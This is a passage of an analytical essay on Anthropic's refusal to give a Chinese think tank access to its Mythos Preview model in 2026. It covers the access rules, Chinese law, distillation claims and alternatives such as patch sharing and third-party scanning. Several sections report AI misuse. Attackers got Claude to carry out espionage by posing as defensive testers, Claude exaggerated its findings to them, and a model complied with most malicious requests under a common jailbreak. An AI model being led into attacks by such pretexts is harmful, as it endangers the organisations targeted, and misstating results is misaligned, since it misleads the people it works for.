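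Anthropic set these limits itself. The US government issued a separate export order on 12 June, which took Fable 5 off the market until the end of the month (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

### The rules by December 2026

In November 2026 several news outlets reported a new Anthropic ban on employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. The same rules apply to Chinese companies, so the reports seemed to mean that Anthropic had tightened its policy on China too. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* ("Anthropic has tightened Claude access rules for companies from Russia", 2026) called the ban on majority-controlled companies the key change. It linked the move to Anthropic's upcoming stock-market listing and a need to remove revenue from customers who broke the regional rules.

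The rule predated Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The update, published on 8 October and effective from 12 November, described most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the supported-regions page that came with the update with the previous version, dated 12 May, and found the two identical. Anyone can repeat that comparison, so it is better evidence than the headlines. It is also consistent with the September 2025 announcement, which had already barred majority-owned companies. Kommersant may still be right that the listing gave Anthropic a reason to enforce its rules more strictly.

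According to Meduza, the rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, as well as companies registered there and their employees, even when those employees are in a supported country. An engineer from a Beijing company therefore cannot use Claude for the firm while on a business trip to Singapore. The rules also exclude companies anywhere in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's companion *Usage Policy* (2026), which sets out what customers may do with the models, covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers as well as direct customers. These versions were still in force in early December 2026.

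None of these tests mentions nationality, so the rules allow a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and works for a Singaporean-owned company to use Claude. In practice, results varied. One subscriber said Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport during a check but withdrew access anyway, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Another passed a check on 31 October, then lost the account after a second one on 12 November. Others showed Chinese passports and kept their access.

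Such stories don't show whether Anthropic was using passports as a shortcut. Some of the people who lost their accounts may have been in China or bought access from a reseller, and either is grounds for an identity check. Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell how often it shut out people its rules allow.

### What a yes in Singapore would have required

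These rules made the Chinese think tank ineligible for even an ordinary Claude subscription in April 2026, regardless of how dangerous Mythos Preview was. China had never been on the list of supported countries, and since September 2025 Anthropic had barred organisations under Chinese control wherever they operated. Asking in Singapore, where Anthropic sells Claude, therefore made no difference.

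Anthropic's regional ban set the Chinese request apart from those of the Indian payment companies and Japanese banks that were also seeking Mythos Preview that spring. Those companies could already buy Anthropic's other models, so Anthropic only had to decide whether to add them to Project Glasswing. The Chinese think tank was not allowed to use any Anthropic model, so Anthropic would have had to waive the ban before giving it access to Mythos Preview, the company's most restricted model.

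Anthropic wrote its own policy and could have made an exception to it for China. But that would have required its leadership's approval and probably a conversation with the White House, which opposed giving the model even to 70 more organisations that month. The Anthropic officials in Singapore could refuse without such approval because the company's published terms already barred Chinese access.

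## Why did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained the Singapore refusal. The closest it came was the spokesperson's remark in June that it prohibits access from within China, which gave no reason for the rule. Its reasons have to be inferred from what it has written about China elsewhere.

Those writings make four arguments: Chinese law can force companies to help the state, Chinese hackers have misused Claude, Chinese laboratories have copied it, and democracies should stay ahead in AI. Anthropic had made all four before April 2026, but some of the evidence it now cites is more recent.

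### Chinese law

When Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025, it wrote that companies under the control of governments like China's "face legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or to cooperate with intelligence services. It added that these companies would find it hard to resist these demands, wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. Anthropic did not accuse any particular company of spying.

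Anthropic didn't name a law in its announcement. The one usually cited is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a similar worry among American officials, who fear that Chinese carmakers' legal duties give Beijing direct access to the data their cars collect.

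China's narrower regulations on reporting software vulnerabilities to the government may matter more for a model that finds security flaws. A laboratory with a model like Mythos might fall under them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises this possibility in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a scathing critique of the company's views on China. He sees "some validity" in the worry, but he also cites a study that found the regulations vague about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be. The study also found reason to doubt that the responsible ministry could handle the volume of reports.

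American law can also force companies to hand over data, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview. The legal argument therefore works only for someone who already believes the Chinese state would do more harm with the model's findings than the American state would.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it identified and alerted the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributed the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

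People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making what Anthropic estimated were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated that share. Claude also exaggerated its findings, reporting login details that did not work and "secrets" that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results.

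Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence" but published no evidence for the link. Its report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators recognise the attackers. Security researchers complained about this at the time, and some also doubted the automation figure. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected the attack's stated speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. This was a big error in an account that outsiders could not check, though it has no bearing on who the attackers were. CSIS repeated Anthropic's account in May 2026 without adding any evidence.

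If the attribution is right, hackers working for Beijing had already used a much weaker Claude model against foreign companies and governments. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs, which Claude ran faster than a human team could. Mythos Preview would have given them a far better way to find and exploit unknown flaws.

The campaign is weaker evidence for the ban itself, because the ban was already in force and had not kept the group out. But the attackers used a product open to ordinary customers, whereas Anthropic chose every organisation that could use Mythos Preview.

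### Copying Claude

Anthropic complained about distillation roughly two months before the Singapore meeting. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Evidence Anthropic described | Company's response |
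|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Account data that led to specific researchers | No immediate statement; it had earlier denied intentionally using OpenAI's outputs |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles | No immediate statement; it later denied copying Claude for its Kimi K3 model |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans | No immediate statement |
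| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 28.8 million | None in press reports of the accusation | No comment |

DeepSeek was the most famous of the three companies named in February, but it accounted for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. Some of its requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful for training another model. Others asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the alleged exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

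Anthropic had a safety objection as well as a commercial one. A copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusals to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model for these purposes.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Most or all of the campaign took place after the Singapore meeting, so it can explain why Anthropic kept its policy but not why it refused in April.

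The US government backed Anthropic. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named the four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies concluded that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported.

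The companies have answered few of the specific claims. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no statement from the first three companies the day after Anthropic accused them. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* mentions an earlier denial by DeepSeek, but that denial concerned OpenAI and one older model. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports that Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's gains to its own design work, and that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's count of Moonshot's traffic.

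China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and asserted that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. An analysis from Fudan University interpreted the dispute as a sign that future American controls would target models and algorithms more directly. Responding to the September advisory, the foreign ministry spoke of "smears" and Chinese self-reliance but did not dispute any details about individual companies, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observed.

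Large-scale copying probably took place. The agencies' advisory makes it hard to dismiss the charge as one company's invention, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records. It is less clear whether the copying was illegal. Using false accounts broke Anthropic's terms, but laboratories routinely distil their own models, and Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal.

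### Keeping democracies ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for an American lead in AI long before Mythos. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in powerful AI, slow its rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In a January 2025 passage that ChinAI quotes, he warned that even if American and Chinese AI systems were equally good, China could probably put more talent and money into military uses, which could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

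Anthropic's fullest statement is *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated 14 May, about three days after the Times reported the Singapore exchange. The paper doesn't mention the exchange. Its central claim is that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic fears that AI could do that work instead. The paper points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale.

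The paper also comes close to explaining why Anthropic would not want China to have Mythos. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had early access to a system that finds and combines software flaws, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Giving China hosted access to Mythos would create a similar but much smaller danger.

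Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one it prefers, the United States has enforced its chip controls, curbed distillation and built a lead of 12 to 24 months. China gets abilities like those of the newest American models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese laboratories are almost level with American ones, and the Chinese military has used AI to get into more of the world's infrastructure.

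Anthropic also thinks a wide lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies have less time for testing and governments are less willing to impose rules. The paper cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

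Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and believes they work best when the United States is well ahead. That explains how its staff could attend the Singapore meeting and still refuse access there.

In his critique of this paper, Ding objects that Amodei's decisive moment keeps moving. The 2025 essay put transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts it in 2028. Citing the history of technologies such as electricity, he also argues that armies and economies take decades to absorb a major invention, so a few months' lead in the laboratory may matter little. And he doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, partly because tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

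The history of electricity is a poor guide to hacking, because an exploit can work on the day someone writes it, whereas an army has to reorganise itself to make good use of drones. The 2025 attackers had needed little more than accounts and ordinary tools. Ding's objection is stronger against the broader claim that China would come to dominate if its models caught up.

### A Chinese bank or power company

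All four arguments seem to assume that China would get fairly free use of the model. Nobody outside the meeting knows whether the think tank wanted that. It could have asked for something much smaller, such as letting one Chinese bank or power company use Anthropic's service to search its own software for flaws, with a cap on use and Anthropic staff reviewing every session.

Distillation would then be a minor worry. Anthropic recognises it by narrow kinds of request repeated tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The smallest campaign it alleged involved 150,000 exchanges. One supervised account could not produce that pattern unnoticed. A few transcripts might still reach a Chinese laboratory, but they would be a poor substitute for bulk collection.

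The argument about a democratic lead is also much weaker here, because a power company that fixes its control software is no closer to building a rival to Claude. The argument would still apply if Anthropic wanted Chinese networks to remain easier to break into than American ones. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, AI helps democracies close their security gaps while China waits years for similar tools. But Anthropic has not publicly argued that Chinese banks should stay vulnerable, and such an argument would be hard to reconcile with its stated respect for the Chinese people.

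The risk of misuse would shrink but not disappear. A named bank has more to lose than an anonymous account holder, and reviewers could stop a session that strayed from the bank's own systems. But the attackers in 2025 got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and a Chinese bank would describe its work similarly. As with the Project Glasswing partners, the decision would depend on whether Anthropic could trust the bank and whether the bank was free to keep its promises.

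Chinese law is therefore the most serious obstacle to even a narrow request. A bank's systems include much software that it did not write, such as operating systems and open-source libraries that American banks also use. Any flaw the model found in that software could be used to break into other users' computers until they installed a patch. The Chinese state could demand the finding from the bank, and Anthropic's reviewers could not prevent this once the bank had read it.

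Anthropic could have reduced that risk by searching only code that the bank alone used, and by reporting any flaw in shared software to that software's developers. But the bank would then have had to show its private code to an American company, and Anthropic would have had to build a special service for a customer its terms excluded. These practical problems may have been reason enough to refuse in April 2026, but they are a weaker objection than the claim that any Chinese access would be dangerous.

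### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic's critics see a simpler, commercial motive: a policy that keeps Chinese laboratories away from Claude and from American chips also holds back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that by June 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. The article describes cheap Chinese imitations as a material risk to a company about to sell shares. Osmonbekov (2026) describes distillation as a cheaper way for Alibaba to close an already narrowing gap, and notes that existing export controls don't cover it.

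The May paper asks the government for several things that would help Anthropic's business: tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and support for exporting American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the paper's timing "no coincidence". Ding doubted that Anthropic, which had recently settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, was the right company to complain about copying. He also suggested that Anthropic heard little criticism from China experts because many of them worked there or hoped to.

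Anthropic also had political reasons to look tough on China. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had declared it a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The dispute began when Anthropic refused to give the department full use of its models, objecting to terms that mentioned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Fortune (2026) reports. After that, being seen to give China its most powerful hacking tool would have been politically risky. Amodei has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, and The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* ranks Anthropic as the most hawkish American laboratory on China.

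But the policy predates the quarrel. Amodei was arguing for an American lead in 2024, and Anthropic adopted the ownership rule in September 2025, expecting to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is small beside a valuation of $965 billion, but the company was worth far less at the time, and companies don't usually give up that much revenue just for show. The loss is evidence that the general policy was sincere. It is little evidence of why Anthropic refused access in Singapore in April, because that refusal cost almost nothing when China was already closed to the company.

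The charge that "too dangerous to release" was a sales pitch is about the model's limited release, not China in particular. The announcement gave Anthropic weeks of publicity, and companies and governments sought access to a product they could not buy. Limiting access may also have been convenient if the company was short of computing power, as White House officials suspected and Anthropic denied.

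The outside tests are the best answer to that charge. Britain's AI Security Institute had no product to sell, and both its results and those that Lee and Brumley checked put Mythos Preview ahead of its rivals. The tests support the claim that the model was unusually dangerous in April 2026, but not the most frightening versions of that claim, which Anthropic did little to discourage in its publicity.

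Anthropic can profit from its China policy and still be right about the danger. Its interests matter most when it makes claims that only it has the evidence for, such as who the 2025 hackers were and how many Chinese exchanges with Claude there were. The legal argument is the hardest to rebut, and it depends least on Anthropic's word because anyone can read the Chinese laws.

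## Why did China want access, and was there a case for granting it?

The think tank's reasons for asking are even less well documented than Anthropic's reasons for refusing. But Chinese officials, security executives and scholars discussed Mythos throughout 2026, and their concerns suggest what a Chinese specialist might have wanted from it that April. Most wanted to protect Chinese networks. Some feared that the United States would use the model against China, and many resented being excluded.

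### Worries about Chinese infrastructure

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the fullest defensive argument. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government services rely heavily on open-source software and common operating systems, and Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in both. Organisations in Project Glasswing could learn of such flaws and fix them early, while Chinese security companies had to find and patch them unaided, which the analysts expected to cost more and leave systems exposed for longer. They also predicted that Chinese security firms would fall further behind foreign ones, according to *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's collection of translated Chinese reactions.

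ChinaTalk adds that a single break-in could expose a great many Chinese users, because many apps require a phone number tied to a national identity card and the largest combine payments, government services and private messages. An anonymous security researcher interviewed by the Chinese outlet X.PIN was less worried about the immediate danger, saying that the flaws Anthropic had published would not let anyone empty an Alipay account, but that attackers would soon need far less skill. The researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their defences first.

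Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and called the creation of Project Glasswing "astute", according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He wanted China to build its own equivalent of Mythos. His company sells security products, so he, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the alarm. In June Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, described the group of organisations with access as an "exclusive AI club". Li (2026), in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, warned that China's security would face grave threats if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards, and, like Zhou, favoured self-reliance.

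Neither Zhou nor Li called for access to the American model. If the Singapore request was a serious proposal, access may have been meant as a stopgap, since a Chinese equivalent would take time to build and the flaws already existed.

It is unclear how far officials shared these worries in the spring. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard conflicting accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some said officials saw Mythos as another hacking problem like those they had handled for years, while others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

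### Mythos as an American weapon

Beijing was already protesting about American AI and hacking five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. News reports had described talks between the US Department of War and leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities and other sensitive networks, which the department reportedly wanted to be able to attack if a conflict broke out. On 2 March, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had conveyed its "solemn concerns" to Washington through several channels. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026) reports that she also accused the United States of "pre-positioning" in China's critical infrastructure, which means gaining hidden access in peacetime to do damage later.

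Anthropic was an unlikely partner for such a plan because of its dispute with the department. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April, and a Chinese official who had followed the March reports could easily have seen the model as the tool the plan needed.

Many in China also doubt that American AI companies act independently of their government. Xiao Qian argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that advisory bodies, export controls and work on technical standards have drawn these companies into national security policy, though they remain commercial firms. Anyone who shares that view would give little weight to Anthropic's assurance that Project Glasswing was defensive.

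By August, unnamed sources were telling Bloomberg that officials in Beijing worried American models could be used against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. In public, the foreign ministry played down the danger. When a reporter asked its spokesman Guo Jiakun on 14 September about calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for AI companies to slow down, he replied that spreading "threat narratives" was in nobody's interest, as Wu and Cao (2026) report in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* ("Foreign ministry: spreading AI threat narratives serves no one's interests").

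On 9 October, while rejecting American accusations of Chinese hacking, Mao called cybersecurity a shared concern and urged Washington to discuss it with China on equal terms. The state news agency Xinhua reported the remarks in *外交部：敦促美方与中方平等对话协商应对网络安全风险* ("Foreign ministry urges US to address cybersecurity risks through equal dialogue") (Shao and Wu, 2026). Their calm tone does not rule out private anxiety, because a government that feels exposed has good reason not to say so.

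Access to Mythos Preview would have eased part of this fear. A Chinese grid operator that ran the model against its own systems would probably have found many of the flaws an American attacker would find with it, and could have fixed them first. Chinese intelligence agencies would have wanted the model for the same reasons as American agencies.

### Shut out of "normal" use

The officials in Bloomberg's report also questioned why Anthropic was denying China its models for "normal purposes". The phrase could cover a bank that wanted to search its own code for flaws, or programmers who wanted the best coding tool. If the officials meant programmers, they were really complaining about Anthropic's general ban on Chinese customers. ChinaTalk notes that Claude is sometimes known in China as the "anti-China AI", though that has not deterred programmers.

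On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account, which often signals official thinking, demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks could begin, that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as everyone else. It also accused Claude of covertly monitoring users, Deccan Chronicle reported.

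In its post, Yuyuantantian demanded that the two countries decide together what counted as a security threat and what was only technological competition. It was fair to press that distinction over the Singapore refusal, because Anthropic had both security and commercial reasons for keeping China out. But a joint decision would have given Beijing a say in who could use an American company's product, which neither Anthropic nor Washington was likely to accept.

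Beijing was drafting countermeasures that August, but not because of the refusal. According to The Standard's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, China was preparing in case Washington moved first against Chinese AI companies, which the United States suspected of training their models on American ones. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted-entity list, but China had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers.

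A recent precedent came on 22 June, when China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) put ten American entities on an export-restriction list and banned sales to them of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The ministry described this as a response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM, 2026). The same step would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China, and The Next Web expected it to be "a signal, not a blow". The foreign ministry had used similar language since the spring. On 24 April it urged the United States to stop "technological coercion", in answer to accusations that Chinese companies were copying American models, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).

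### Two flaws, one shared and one Chinese

IDC's complaint that China could not get the fixes is only partly right. In a hypothetical case, banks in New York and Shanghai use the same free library for compressing files. On 1 June a Project Glasswing partner running Mythos Preview discovers that a specially made file lets an attacker take over any server that opens it. The partner tells the library's maintainers the same day and begins blocking such files on its own servers. On 15 July the maintainers publish a patch, which the Shanghai bank can download that afternoon without ever having had access to the model.

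The Shanghai bank was still worse off for 44 days, because the partner could protect itself while the bank did not know the flaw existed. The bank also had to install the patch quickly, before attackers could use it to work out the flaw. But a New York bank outside Project Glasswing was in the same position.

Suppose a power company in Shanghai runs a control program that a Chinese firm wrote for Chinese grid operators. The source code is private, and nobody outside China uses the program. No Project Glasswing partner has a reason to examine it, so no defender uses Mythos Preview to look for its flaws. Among the model's users, only an intelligence agency planning to attack the Chinese grid would have much reason to look. Otherwise, a serious flaw would go unnoticed until a Chinese engineer or an attacker found it without the model.

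In practice, users can't always get a fix. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November still had no known patch, so users in China and elsewhere had nothing to download. Many private Chinese programs also contain copies of open-source libraries. When a library's maintainers publish a patch, users of those programs have to wait for the Chinese maker to add it.

Other models also check some Chinese software for flaws. In September 2026 China published 119 proposals for new data security standards and invited researchers worldwide to attack them. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 findings from the first two months. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of them, and the researchers rated 25 of those 63 critical. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63, according to AsiaOne's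 *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

These proposals were public, and their designers wanted people to attack them. No such competition invites people to attack a power company's control program, and Chinese defenders had weaker models in April. Still, the results show that by December a flaw could be found without Mythos.

Access would therefore have helped China most with software that only China uses. Using Mythos on that software would also have posed the least risk to Americans, since attackers cannot use a flaw in it to break into an American network. American intelligence agencies might have lost ways into Chinese systems, but Anthropic never gave that as a reason for refusing.

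### The case for some access

The simplest argument for access was that Chinese and American companies run much of the same code. A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in a shared library and reported it to the maintainers would make American users safer too. The argument was good in principle, but the maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so extra searching would mainly have added to the backlog. They needed people to write and test patches, which Chinese engineers could do without Mythos Preview.

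A better argument is that damage from a cyberattack on China could spread across borders. Just before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic. They credit the comparison to S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang. MacCarthy and Schonander give no estimate, and a factory can usually recover from an attack on its computers faster than a country recovers from a pandemic. But foreign manufacturers depend on Chinese parts, so Americans have an interest in how well Chinese factories defend themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander used the point to argue for government talks about shared risks and did not propose giving China the model.

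Some access might also have reduced mistrust. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that Washington proposes guardrails that would bind other countries when the American lead in a technology is small, and tries to keep the technology from them when the lead is large. An outright refusal fitted that pattern, and even a small exception, such as one for Chinese hospitals, would have been evidence against it.

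But the exception might not have built much trust. Many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise will survive a change of government or a hostile Congress. Hosted access is also easy to withdraw. The US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newer models in June, so a Chinese hospital with access in May might have lost it within weeks and concluded that the sceptics had been right.

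### The case against

A finding that helps a defender fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, and Anthropic could not control how a finding was used once a Chinese user had read it. If the flaw was in software used in both countries, American systems were at risk too.

Chinese law makes this worse. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a commentary by Nikita Shah, describes legislation that compels companies to pass the vulnerabilities they find directly to the state. The main rules, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, issued in 2021, give makers of software and network equipment two days to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry. They also forbid anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

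The regulations require makers to report flaws within two days. They encourage other people who find flaws to report them, but don't set them the same deadline. A Chinese bank that found a flaw in a foreign library might therefore have no clear duty to tell the ministry. In practice, the ministry has expected more. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging library used worldwide, and reported it to the maintainers. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Any Chinese company with access to Mythos Preview would have had that penalty in mind when deciding whether to report a flaw.

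The Chinese state also has hackers ready to use what it learns. Shah describes two groups that American officials link to Beijing. Salt Typhoon got so far into American telephone networks that two years later the United States could not be confident the group was gone. It searched the stolen data for particular people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance when they were candidates. Volt Typhoon, which Shah attributes to the Chinese military, broke into American military installations overseas and showed that it could sabotage them. Beijing rejects American accusations of hacking and says it prosecutes hackers under its own laws.

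Such groups need a steady supply of new flaws because defenders eventually fix the old ones. That is the strongest reason to keep Mythos Preview away from anyone who might have to share its findings with these groups.

But Shah also regards China as a peer of the United States in cyberspace, and ahead of it in some offensive abilities. This counts against the argument, because one more tool would have added less to hackers who were already strong. She even mentions suggestions that China built its own version of Mythos Preview years ago, though she offers no evidence for them. In July Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thought Chinese models might match Mythos at hacking "within the next few months", according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). If so, the refusal could only delay Chinese hackers, though a delay was worth having while thousands of flaws awaited patches.

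For shared software, Anthropic had the stronger argument in April 2026. Chinese users would mostly have gained an earlier warning of flaws, whereas the Chinese state could have learned of flaws to use against everyone else. For software that only China uses, the security case for refusing was much weaker, and the difficulty was mostly the practical one of keeping a search within that software.

### Patches, joint tests and outside scanners

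Sharing patches and warnings is the easiest option, and open-source projects already publish their patches. Anthropic or its partners could also tell Chinese users how urgent a patch was on the day it came out. This would help attackers little, since they can study the patch anyway. A warning before the patch came out would be riskier, because it would describe a flaw that was still open on American machines. The two governments could also exchange some information about how criminals misuse AI, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested.

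The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) favors this sort of work over controls on who may use a model. It argues that restricted releases and export controls do little to fix weak infrastructure and may draw money and attention away from patching. This is also a reason not to expect too much from access. A Chinese hospital that is slow to install patches would remain easy to attack even if it had Mythos. Sharing patches would not help with the Shanghai power company's control program either, because nobody outside China would have written a patch for it.

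Joint testing would let experts from both countries measure what a model can do and compare methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or use it as an attacker would. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms agreements, though they concede that the comparison is imperfect. Joint tests might have helped Chinese officials judge how dangerous Mythos Preview was, but they would not have repaired any Chinese software.

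It is harder to agree on how to run such tests. In a white-box test, outsiders inspect a model's weights and code, and some Chinese experts already feared that this would be a cover for spying. In a black-box test, outsiders see only the model's answers, so neither side could be sure that the other had submitted the model it actually used. Chinese testers would also have needed some access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just refused. Anthropic could have limited them to dummy programs with planted flaws, so that nothing they found would work against a real system.

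A third party could also do the scanning. Nobody seems to have proposed this publicly for Mythos, but it fits the Chinese control program better than the other options. The program's maker could give its code to a security firm in Singapore that both sides accept. The firm would run Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service and send back repaired code, without any exploits. If it found a flaw in a shared library, it would report the flaw to the library's maintainers and tell the Chinese maker only once the patch was public.

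The Chinese maker could compare the old code with the new and work out what had been wrong. Americans would lose little, because none of them run the program. The arrangement therefore meets most of Anthropic's security concerns, as long as the firm is honest and checks where the software is used.

It does much less for China. The maker would have to show foreigners the code that controls its country's power grid, and the code would pass through the servers of an American company whose model the NSA was reportedly using. Chinese officials had complained in March about American reconnaissance of such facilities, and the 2021 regulations were meant to keep foreigners from learning about unpublished flaws. Running the model on a sealed computer inside China would remove this worry, but Anthropic would have to hand over the weights, and then nobody could limit the model to defence.

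So a Chinese power company would probably have turned down the arrangement that was safest for the Americans, though hospitals or universities with less sensitive software might have accepted it. A small trial with them would have been the most sensible form of access to offer, but its value to China would have been modest.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a related decision later in the year about what to tell the rest of the world. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 5 December they published a joint statement, leaving out their methods and the names of the algorithms. Anthropic (2026) stated that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat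 to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies were the first to announce that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries. The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency issued a similar warning.

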